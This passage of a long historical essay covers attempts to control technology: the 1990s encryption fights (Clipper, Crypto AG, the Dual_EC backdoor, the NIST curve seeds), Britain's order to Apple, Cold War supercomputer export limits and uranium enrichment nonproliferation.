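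Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. In 1994 Blaze found that a determined user could bypass the government's access feature and still use Skipjack's encryption. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had known this and accepted it. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to use a different device, which was probably true but was the same objection Leahy had raised.

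Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze is more modest about its effect. He thinks key escrow would have failed even with a stronger design, because the hardware was too expensive and a growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target for spies. AT&T was the only company that ever produced a full product based on the chip.

The administration tried again in July 1996 with a plan it called key recovery, in which trusted private companies would hold the keys. It rewarded firms that cooperated by letting them export 56-bit products. Many cooperated at first. Apple, IBM and nine other companies formed an alliance to develop key recovery that grew to more than 50 members, as Jarvis and Martin recount in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

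In May 1997 a group of leading cryptographers published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They left civil liberties aside and asked whether such a system could work. Their answer was that it would mean large sacrifices in security and much higher costs, and that building it securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". This is weaker than a proof that nobody could ever do it, but it moved the burden onto the government. Jim Dempsey, of the industry-funded group that coordinated the paper, told Jarvis and Martin that it stopped officials from saying "Trust us." (He was hardly a neutral judge of its influence.)

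The other difficulty was selling to foreign customers. A bank in Frankfurt had little reason to buy equipment that American officials could unlock, and *It Came From Planet Clipper* warned that such products would sell badly where local products without a wiretap feature were available. Diplomacy might have solved this by persuading other governments to adopt escrow too. France supported the American proposals, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them. In 1997 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission explicitly rejected it.

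Jarvis and Martin conclude that the fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. They base this partly on interviews, more than 20 years later, with about a dozen of the people involved, who disagreed. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought that the court rulings on encryption code were the main cause. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, remembered that briefings for senior officials never presented those cases as important to the policy.

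Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, thought the commercial argument against escrow won without close scrutiny. He suggested that a company could have left the keys for products sold in Turkey with the Turkish authorities, but nobody relied on the NSA to judge what customers would buy. He may be right that foreigners would have accepted some version of escrow, but companies did not want to test this and the government could not force them to.

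### The Swiss company that belonged to the CIA

Crypto AG's customers did not know that anyone else could read their messages. The Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin had founded the company, which became one of the world's leading makers of encryption machines. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement about the company in Munich, according to the German broadcaster DW. As its hidden owners, they rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes. Daily Sabah (2020) reported that the company supplied about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, between the Second World War and the early 2000s.

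The full story came out on 11 February 2020, when the Washington Post published Greg Miller's *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (2020) as part of a joint investigation with German and Swiss broadcasters. The article drew on the two agencies' own histories of the operation. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation gave no direct access to the messages of the two governments that mattered most to Washington.

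The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA did not sell the company's assets until 2018, according to The Daily Beast. The last 20 of the CIA's 48 years of ownership were probably less valuable, since by then governments could get good encryption from many other places.

Clipper needed millions of people to accept a weakness they knew about, while Crypto AG needed only a few hundred officials around the world to trust a Swiss brand. Few of those officials could have found the flaw themselves. In an internal history, the CIA boasted that foreign governments were "paying good money" to have their secrets read. The business survived even though people had long believed that the machines were rigged, which is why Bruce Schneier, in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), called the revelations "not new news".

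### Backdoors in public standards, real and suspected

An agency can also hide a way in where anyone can read the specification. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a generator called Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted. It relied on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a type of mathematical curve, and NIST did not explain how anyone had chosen them. Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which

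*P* = *dQ*

That person can use a short stretch of the generator's output to calculate everything it will produce next, including other people's keys. Whoever picked the points could easily have chosen *d* first, but nobody else had a practical way to find it.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing the agency's efforts to weaken commercial encryption, and NIST told people to stop using the generator. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence is circumstantial, but few cryptographers doubt that the backdoor exists, and Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, treats it as fact.

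Similar suspicions arose about a much more widely used technology, the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a piece of software. Each of the suspect curves came from a 160-bit number, called a seed, that the NSA had supplied without explanation. A hash function turned the seed into part of the curve's definition, so the NSA could not choose a curve directly. But it could have tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

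In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had traced the NIST elliptic curve seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The old story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, confirmed Claude's finding in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the procedure.

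The result makes a backdoor much less plausible, because it leaves the NSA so few seeds to search. The agency could still have chosen when to run the procedure, but a year has only about 32 million seconds, and there are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. It could have found a weak curve this way only if the secret weakness were fairly common among curves. Valsorda notes that the procedure gives roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest. Still, the agency seems not to have backdoored these curves, although they would have been a far more valuable target than Dual_EC.

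### Who won the Crypto Wars?

Kehl and colleagues think that the defenders of encryption won, and the public record supports this view. The government gave up Clipper, key recovery and the export limits. When Congress required telephone companies to keep their digital networks open to wiretaps in 1994, privacy groups secured a clause saying that a company need not decrypt what its customers had encrypted themselves. Strong encryption went on to protect online banking, medical records and much else. In September 2014 Apple announced that it would encrypt its phones by default, and Google followed within days. James Comey, the director of the FBI, complained that this let people "place themselves beyond the law". He would have had little reason to complain if the government had secretly kept all the access it wanted.

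The best argument for the other side is that the government gave up a public fight and kept much of its access by other means. Crypto AG stayed in business throughout the 1990s, and NIST standardised Dual_EC six years after the export rules fell. The NSA also expected to gain access through other people's mistakes. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the agency thought any small company that wrote its own encryption would get something wrong.

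The police also seemed able to get evidence despite encryption. American authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and Blaze points out that they encountered encryption in only six and still got the evidence each time. He explains that investigators can usually find a readable copy of a message somewhere, such as on a phone or a company's server. However, his figures predate phones that encrypt their contents by default, and they cover only wiretaps, so they are a poor guide to how often the police now encounter locked phones.

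Blaze's explanation has held up better than his numbers. He argues that encryption is very good at preventing mass interception of everyone's messages but does remarkably little to protect a person the government has singled out. The evidence fits both claims. As encryption spread, governments lost easy access to whatever passed along a cable, but they could still get at chosen targets if they were willing to spend money and effort.

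Even Crypto AG, the most successful of the covert methods, did not keep encryption from anyone. It let two governments read other people's messages by selling those people more encryption machines. It is good evidence that a state can secretly exploit a technology for decades, but much weaker evidence that a state can keep others from obtaining it.

The 2013 disclosures also harmed the agencies. Customers lost trust in American technology companies, and the companies responded by encrypting more of their traffic and products. A government can therefore end up with less access than before when its secret access becomes public.

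### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has gone back to demanding access by law, although it tried to keep the demand secret. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that the notice obliges the company to be able to help when it receives a warrant, which can include removing encryption the company has applied, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

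The dispute is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Normally Apple holds the keys to a customer's backups and photos and can decrypt them for the police. With the setting on, only the customer's devices have the keys. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to be able to provide data protected by the setting from users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and challenged the order.

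American politicians objected loudly. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the court hearing the case. Britain reportedly issued a new order the following month. The new order covers only users in the UK, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). Apple brought a second case in July 2026.

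On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, and rejected the government's argument that saying so would damage national security. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the contents remain secret. A government spokesperson, quoted by Alexander Martin in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), said that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain help it has given for years. Apple says that it has never built a backdoor and never will. The two statements can be reconciled, because Apple can already open ordinary accounts, but to open accounts with the stronger setting it would have to take back keys that it deliberately gave up.

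In 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, argued that the details of any access scheme would probably become public and that criminals would not simply switch to another service. If they are right, Leahy's objection to Clipper is much weaker, and a government could get useful access without keeping the scheme secret, though the objections about security would remain.

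So far the British demand has stopped only new customers in Britain from using the setting. Apple still offers it everywhere else, and as of 21 November 2026 it had set no deadline for existing British users to turn it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The tribunal expects to hear the main case in the first half of 2027, including Apple's argument that the Act does not let the government regulate the security features a company offers. Whatever the judges decide, people in Britain can still encrypt their files before uploading them, though most probably won't, just as most people did not use PGP in the 1990s.

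## Export limits on supercomputers, from the Cold War to the 2000s

Supercomputers looked much easier to control than encryption programs, which anyone with a copy could duplicate. A supercomputer was a large machine that only a few firms knew how to build, and until the early 1980s nearly all of those firms were American. Leicht counts supercomputers among the technologies that states have absorbed. Export limits held for most of the Cold War but stopped working in the 1990s, even though American firms still dominated the market, because ordinary computers had become so fast.

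### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in January 1950. The United States and six Western European countries founded it to keep militarily useful technology from the communist states, and by 1953 it had 15 members, including Japan. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. In CoCom's early years, the United States had strong influence over the other members because it was paying for much of Europe's recovery (Office of Technology Assessment, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, 1979).

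CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, which included computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial goods unless all the others consented. They could sell some of the rest in limited quantities, or on condition that they monitored how the buyer used them.

CoCom delegates met in Paris every week to consider exceptions to the export limits, and they rarely refused them. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had opposed 30 of those. Computers made up well over half the value of the sales they approved. The United States was the strictest member but also made about half the requests, since it led the world in computers. In practice, CoCom let through a good deal of computing equipment after officials had looked at the machine and the buyer.

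### Did it slow Soviet computing?

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, judged that the controls on powerful computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations". It found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained such a machine and put it to use. Soviet engineers, who could not make fast chips, tried to compensate by combining many slow ones. Their most powerful computer to reach series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million calculations a second, compared with a peak of 160 million for the Cray-1, an American machine from the 1970s.

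*The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, also concludes that CoCom worked, but it describes far more smuggling. One ring supplied the Soviet Union with semiconductor equipment from 1977 to 1980, and another scheme diverted American VAX computers in 1983. The worst scandal involved Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, which supplied computer-controlled machine tools in the early 1980s. Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded them as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The tools helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. The United States punished both companies, though it had not punished suppliers in earlier cases.

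Soviet computing was clearly weak, but CoCom was only one possible cause. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that ministries and factories bid against each other for the same smuggled goods. A truck factory, the state tourism company and the Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer. The Soviet Union wasted the machines it had and would probably have lagged without an embargo, but being forced to rely on smugglers can only have made things worse.

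CoCom also became better at choosing what to restrict. In July 1984 its members allowed more types of finished computers to be sold to the Soviet bloc but widened the ban on the designs and blueprints for making them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984). This was sensible because a finished computer would help one laboratory for a few years, while a production line could have supplied the whole country.

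### A speed limit for exports

By then Japanese companies were making supercomputers too. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales, and for seven years officials kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines by name. Manufacturers complained that they could not tell what the rules were. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

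Exporters calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly from how many operations its processors could perform each second and the length of the numbers they handled. The rule was easy to apply because nobody had to run a program on the computer, but the result was only a theoretical maximum. A computer that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory may have a high rating and still be slow at useful work.

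From 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy anything, while countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel were among some 50 countries in Tier 3, where civilian customers could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military customers could buy only those of up to 2,000.

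In the table below, the figures for 1992 and 1994 are the official definition of a supercomputer. The later ones are the limits for civilian buyers in Tier 3. (The separate military limit disappeared during 2000.)

| Date of rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
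| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

Officials gave much the same reason each time. The Bureau of Export Administration cited "rapid technological advances in computing capability" in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the rules in force in 1996, a Chinese university would have needed a licence to import many of them.

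### The Power Mac G4

When President Clinton visited the computer company Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the export limit because the firm's workstations now counted as supercomputers. In 1999, a personal computer also counted as one.

Apple (1999) launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999, billing it as the first personal computer to perform more than a billion calculations a second. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, its 400 MHz chip had a rating of 2,469 MTOPS. That was far below the civilian limit for Tier 3, which had just risen to 12,300, but military buyers there still needed a licence for anything above 2,000. A 1997 law passed by Congress also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to anyone in Tier 3, and four departments had ten days to object.

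A company that sells through shops can hardly notify the government about each customer. This probably explains why, according to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January 2000. Apple used the restriction in its advertising, and later accounts have exaggerated it. The G4 came under the Commerce Department's ordinary rules for goods with civilian and military uses, but Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* attributes the ban to the Pentagon, and Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* says that the government classified the computer as a munition.

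President Clinton had announced in July, a month before the launch, that the 2,000 limit would rise to 6,500. The law required a six-month wait before the change took effect, so the government was still restricting a desktop computer under a limit it had already decided to raise.

### Building a supercomputer from small ones

Even if the limit had kept up with desktop computers, buyers could still have got around it by joining many small machines into a large one. India was an early example. In 1986 it bought an American Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau, on terms that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Several Indian institutes then built their own machines from chips on general sale. By 1992 one of them had the Param 8600, which combined 64 processors and could perform up to 1.5 billion calculations a second. India later installed Param systems in several other countries,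 including Russia, Germany and Canada.

GAO's figures show how the arithmetic worked for computers with several processors. In 1999 one Intel Pentium III Xeon chip had a rating of 1,283 MTOPS, and each extra chip in the same computer added about 1,100. A machine with *n* chips therefore had a rating of roughly

1,283 + 1,100 × (*n* − 1)

Civilian buyers in China and Russia could import processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS without a licence, along with most of the other parts of a computer. Seven chips were enough to pass 7,000 MTOPS, so these buyers could assemble a computer that they could not have bought whole. In December 2000 GAO reported that clustering, or joining separate computers together, had made the control system ineffective.

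That may have been too strong. Clustering works well for problems that divide into pieces, such as trying encryption keys, and Goodman and colleagues had concluded in 1995 that code-breaking could no longer justify the controls. On other problems it performs badly, because the computers spend their time waiting for each other's results. For example, processing the signals from a submarine-hunting sonar array used only about a tenth of the power of a machine with many separate processors. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that a cluster could not match a true supercomputer.

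Some buyers evaded the rules. Russia acquired 16 IBM computers without the necessary licence and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute bought a Sun computer through a dealer in Hong Kong and had to return it. The United States could inspect very few of the machines it sold. By January 2002 the backlog of inspections in China was about 700, though some were for computers too old to matter.

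### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether any performance limit could work. They started from three conditions: some important military tasks must require a powerful computer, some hostile country must be able to carry out those tasks, and it must be possible to control the computers. The first and last conditions set a range for the limit.

The floor, *F*, depends on what the other side can get anyway. If *U* is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot realistically control, and *D* is the speed of the fastest one the target country can make or buy elsewhere, then

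*F* = max(*U*, *D*)

Computers are hard to control when they are small, sell in large numbers, pass through independent dealers and accept extra processors easily. The ceiling, *C*, is the computing power needed for the least demanding military task that still lies above the floor. A sensible limit *T* satisfies

*F* ≤ *T* ≤ *C*

If officials set the limit below the floor, they burden exporters without stopping anyone. If they set it above the ceiling, they allow at least one task they could have prevented. And if every important task needs less power than the floor, no limit is worth having. The same test could apply to current limits on AI chips or to proposed compute limits on AI training.

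The limit of 7,000 MTOPS was barely justified in January 1996. Goodman and colleagues estimated the floor at about 4,800 for that year and found a group of military tasks that needed 7,000 to 8,000. But they expected the floor to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and to pass 16,000 by the end of the decade. By their figures, the limit made sense for about a year, yet it stayed in force until July 1999. The 2,000 limit for military buyers, which later applied to the G4, was already below the floor when it took effect.

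They had recommended a review at least every 12 months. Reviews would have kept the limit inside the range for longer, but could not have protected the tasks that the floor had already passed. The computing power a given task requires never rises, and it tends to fall as programmers find better methods. A performance limit can therefore protect a particular task only for a while, and it stays useful only if new military tasks that need the latest machines keep appearing. In 1995 most candidates were systems that had to work in real time in a small space, such as radar processing aboard an aircraft.

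The test also depends on someone's judgement of what is "uncontrollable", and the computer industry had an obvious interest in that judgement. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the Stanford study for lacking evidence on this point. The rise to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 seems even less justified. An industry group had asked for a higher limit, and the Bush administration told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked with the companies and found that only one was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to. The administration also had not completed the security studies that Congress required, so it could not say how useful faster computers would be to Chinese weapons designers.

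The Commerce Department rejected the criticism, and the State Department replied that clustering had made the limit pointless anyway. They may have been right about the general direction. But foreign competition was not what had defeated the controls. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a government-sponsored study from 1998, found that American firms and their partners still dominated sales of all but the smallest computers, and concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The United States still had its chokepoint in the late 1990s, but could not use it against China without restricting chips that its own companies were selling by the million.

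### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on whom to keep technology from. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of July 1996, admitted Russia and was much looser. Members agree on lists of arms and sensitive goods and tell each other about some of their sales, but each government decides for itself what to license and none can veto another's exports. A country may sell what another has just refused to sell. The 33 governments that agreed on the 64-bit encryption limit in 1998 did so as Wassenaar members.

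The United States raised its computer limit in 2002 without waiting for the other members to agree, and State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make later agreements harder to reach. The members agreed in December 2005 to replace MTOPS with a measure that counts only high-precision arithmetic. The United States adopted the new measure the following year in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*.

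Wassenaar's members had more trouble controlling software. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry mostly covered the tools for creating and controlling spyware, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, rather than the spyware itself. Security researchers use much the same tools and knowledge to find and report flaws. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in 2015, researchers and software companies objected that an engineer might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a bug. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The United States issued its own rule in 2021, eight years after agreeing to the control.

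## Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapons, a control that has partly held

Export limits on supercomputers failed because ordinary computers kept getting faster. A simple atomic bomb, by contrast, needs about as much enriched uranium today as in 1945. More than 80 years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no other technology offers stronger evidence that control can last. It is less clear that the weapons stayed rare because governments kept the technology from others. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state can now enrich uranium without foreign help. If he is right, most countries lack the bomb because they don't want it enough.

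### Why the material matters more than the design

Designing a bomb stopped being much of an obstacle long ago. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design one from published information. They took less than three years, and experts judged that the result would probably work. Libya later bought drawings of a bomb on the black market but never came close to having a bomb, because it could not make the fissile material.

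Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The other 0.7% is almost all uranium-235, which can, and bomb designers want a mixture with about 90% of it. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a slight difference in weight, repeating a feeble process many times. (The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which requires a reactor and a plant to treat its spent fuel. Both are hard to hide.)

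The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. It employed some 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres under a single roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Suppose a plant turns *F* kilograms of natural uranium into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, and that the fractions of uranium-235 in them are *x*ᶠ, *x*ᵖ and *x*ʷ. The work *S* is

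*S* = *P* · *V*(*x*ᵖ) + *W* · *V*(*x*ʷ) − *F* · *V*(*x*ᶠ), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 units of enrichment work, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A simple bomb containing 25 kilograms of this enriched uranium takes around 4,800 units. Roughly three-quarters of that work goes into reaching 4%, a typical level for power-station fuel. A country that enriches its own fuel has therefore learned most of what it needs for a bomb, and can do most of the work, without breaking any rule.

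### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed that no country should own enrichment plants. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a board of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The board thought inspections alone would not be enough. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). It would spread the plants across several countries so that no country gained a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

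Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, made it harsher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, which neither the Soviet Union nor anyone else could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then backed out. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and discuss how to check on each other afterwards, and that the veto stay.

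Neither side changed its position in the next six months. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. Ten countries supported the plan in the vote on 31 December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which killed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

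Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that it would probably have failed anyway. A later treaty did better, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, offers one explanation. Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve an American advantage. But by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both preferred that no more countries get nuclear weapons.

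### Treaties, inspectors and bombs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, and those countries promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The other members promised not to acquire weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors work rather like auditors, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. They track all the nuclear material a country has declared and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits.

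Inspectors can easily miss a nuclear programme that a government doesn't declare. Iraq secretly worked on centrifuges, a newer kind of enrichment machine, with help from the German company H+H Metalform. David Albright, who had worked with the inspectors in Iraq, told a Wilson Center seminar that only the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. Governments then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes that those powers apply only in countries that consent.

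Countries that export nuclear technology also coordinate what they sell. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Like CoCom, the group works from lists of sensitive goods, but it includes rival powers. A letter circulated by the IAEA (2011) lists China, Russia, Brazil and Kazakhstan among the members.

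Besides controlling equipment, the United States promised to protect West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to want their own bombs. In the 1970s it also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to stop weapons work. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

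### Fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether India's single test counts. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

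Kennedy gave his figure as a warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified it with "unless we are successful". If anything, the figure was too low as an estimate of how many countries would be interested in nuclear weapons. A table in Kemp's *Research Activities* lists 22 more countries that at some time sought or wanted nuclear weapons, or at least the option of building them. They include Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and Canada. About two-thirds of the countries that showed an interest never built a bomb.

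### The centrifuge

Governments were first confident in controls because nobody could hide another Oak Ridge, but the gas centrifuge removed that reason for confidence. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry that gas to the next centrifuge, which enriches it a little more, and so on through a long chain.

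Kemp, quoted by Milan, writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

In 1954 American officials tried to keep centrifuges from spreading by preventing a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). But the government later released a good design itself. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia. His final report of July 1960 was unclassified, and anyone could ask for a copy. Each of his centrifuges was about 30 centimetres long and did 0.43 units of separative work a year, so about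 11,000 of them could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

The government made later work secret, but its own experts did not expect this to be enough. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, from the National Security Archive, describes an estimate that even a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, could have a centrifuge plant in about eight years, but only with help from a more advanced country. It would also have trouble keeping the whole plant secret.

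Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied that sort of help. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He helped build Pakistan's bomb, and then he and his network of suppliers sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and its centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge. The Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* includes a photograph of them there.

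### Kemp's 21 programmes

Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes to test whether a country had to buy or steal the technology, as the example of Khan's customers suggested. He used previously secret American and British studies and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries obtained centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*: 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

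Some of these efforts were tiny. Australia's began with two engineers and had three to six researchers in its first three years. These efforts could start with simple, slow machines and improve them later. Kemp thinks technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, because the designs stayed the same while ordinary workshops got better.

A country still needs the ability to run a research programme. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back. Export controls can make such problems worse. Kemp does not want to abolish controls, because he accepts that they are useful against high-performance centrifuges and routes to a bomb that don't use centrifuges.

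### Motives, or time for diplomacy

Kemp wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek bombs, such as fear of an enemy or a wish for status. Italy and Sweden are good evidence for his view. Both developed centrifuges but neither built a weapon, so something other than a lack of technology must have stopped them. He thinks most such countries valued their economic and security ties with the United States and its allies more than a bomb, and that public condemnation of nuclear weapons also helped restrain them.

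Kemp's count weakens the case for controls less than it first seems to, because many of the countries that succeeded alone did not urgently want a bomb. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya did want one, or at least the means to make one, and all four sought designs and parts abroad. They must have thought the help was worth the risk of getting caught. Kemp could reply that they wanted to save time and did not strictly need the help, but defenders of controls say delay is their aim.

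A country that has to develop its own centrifuges spends years on problems that a supplier could have solved. In that time its government may fall, an ally may offer protection, or negotiators may reach a deal. Iran got its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987 and still had no bomb in 2015, when it agreed to run only about 5,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. Controls were one of several reasons for its slow progress. The delay left time to negotiate the agreement, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran went on to enrich uranium further than before.

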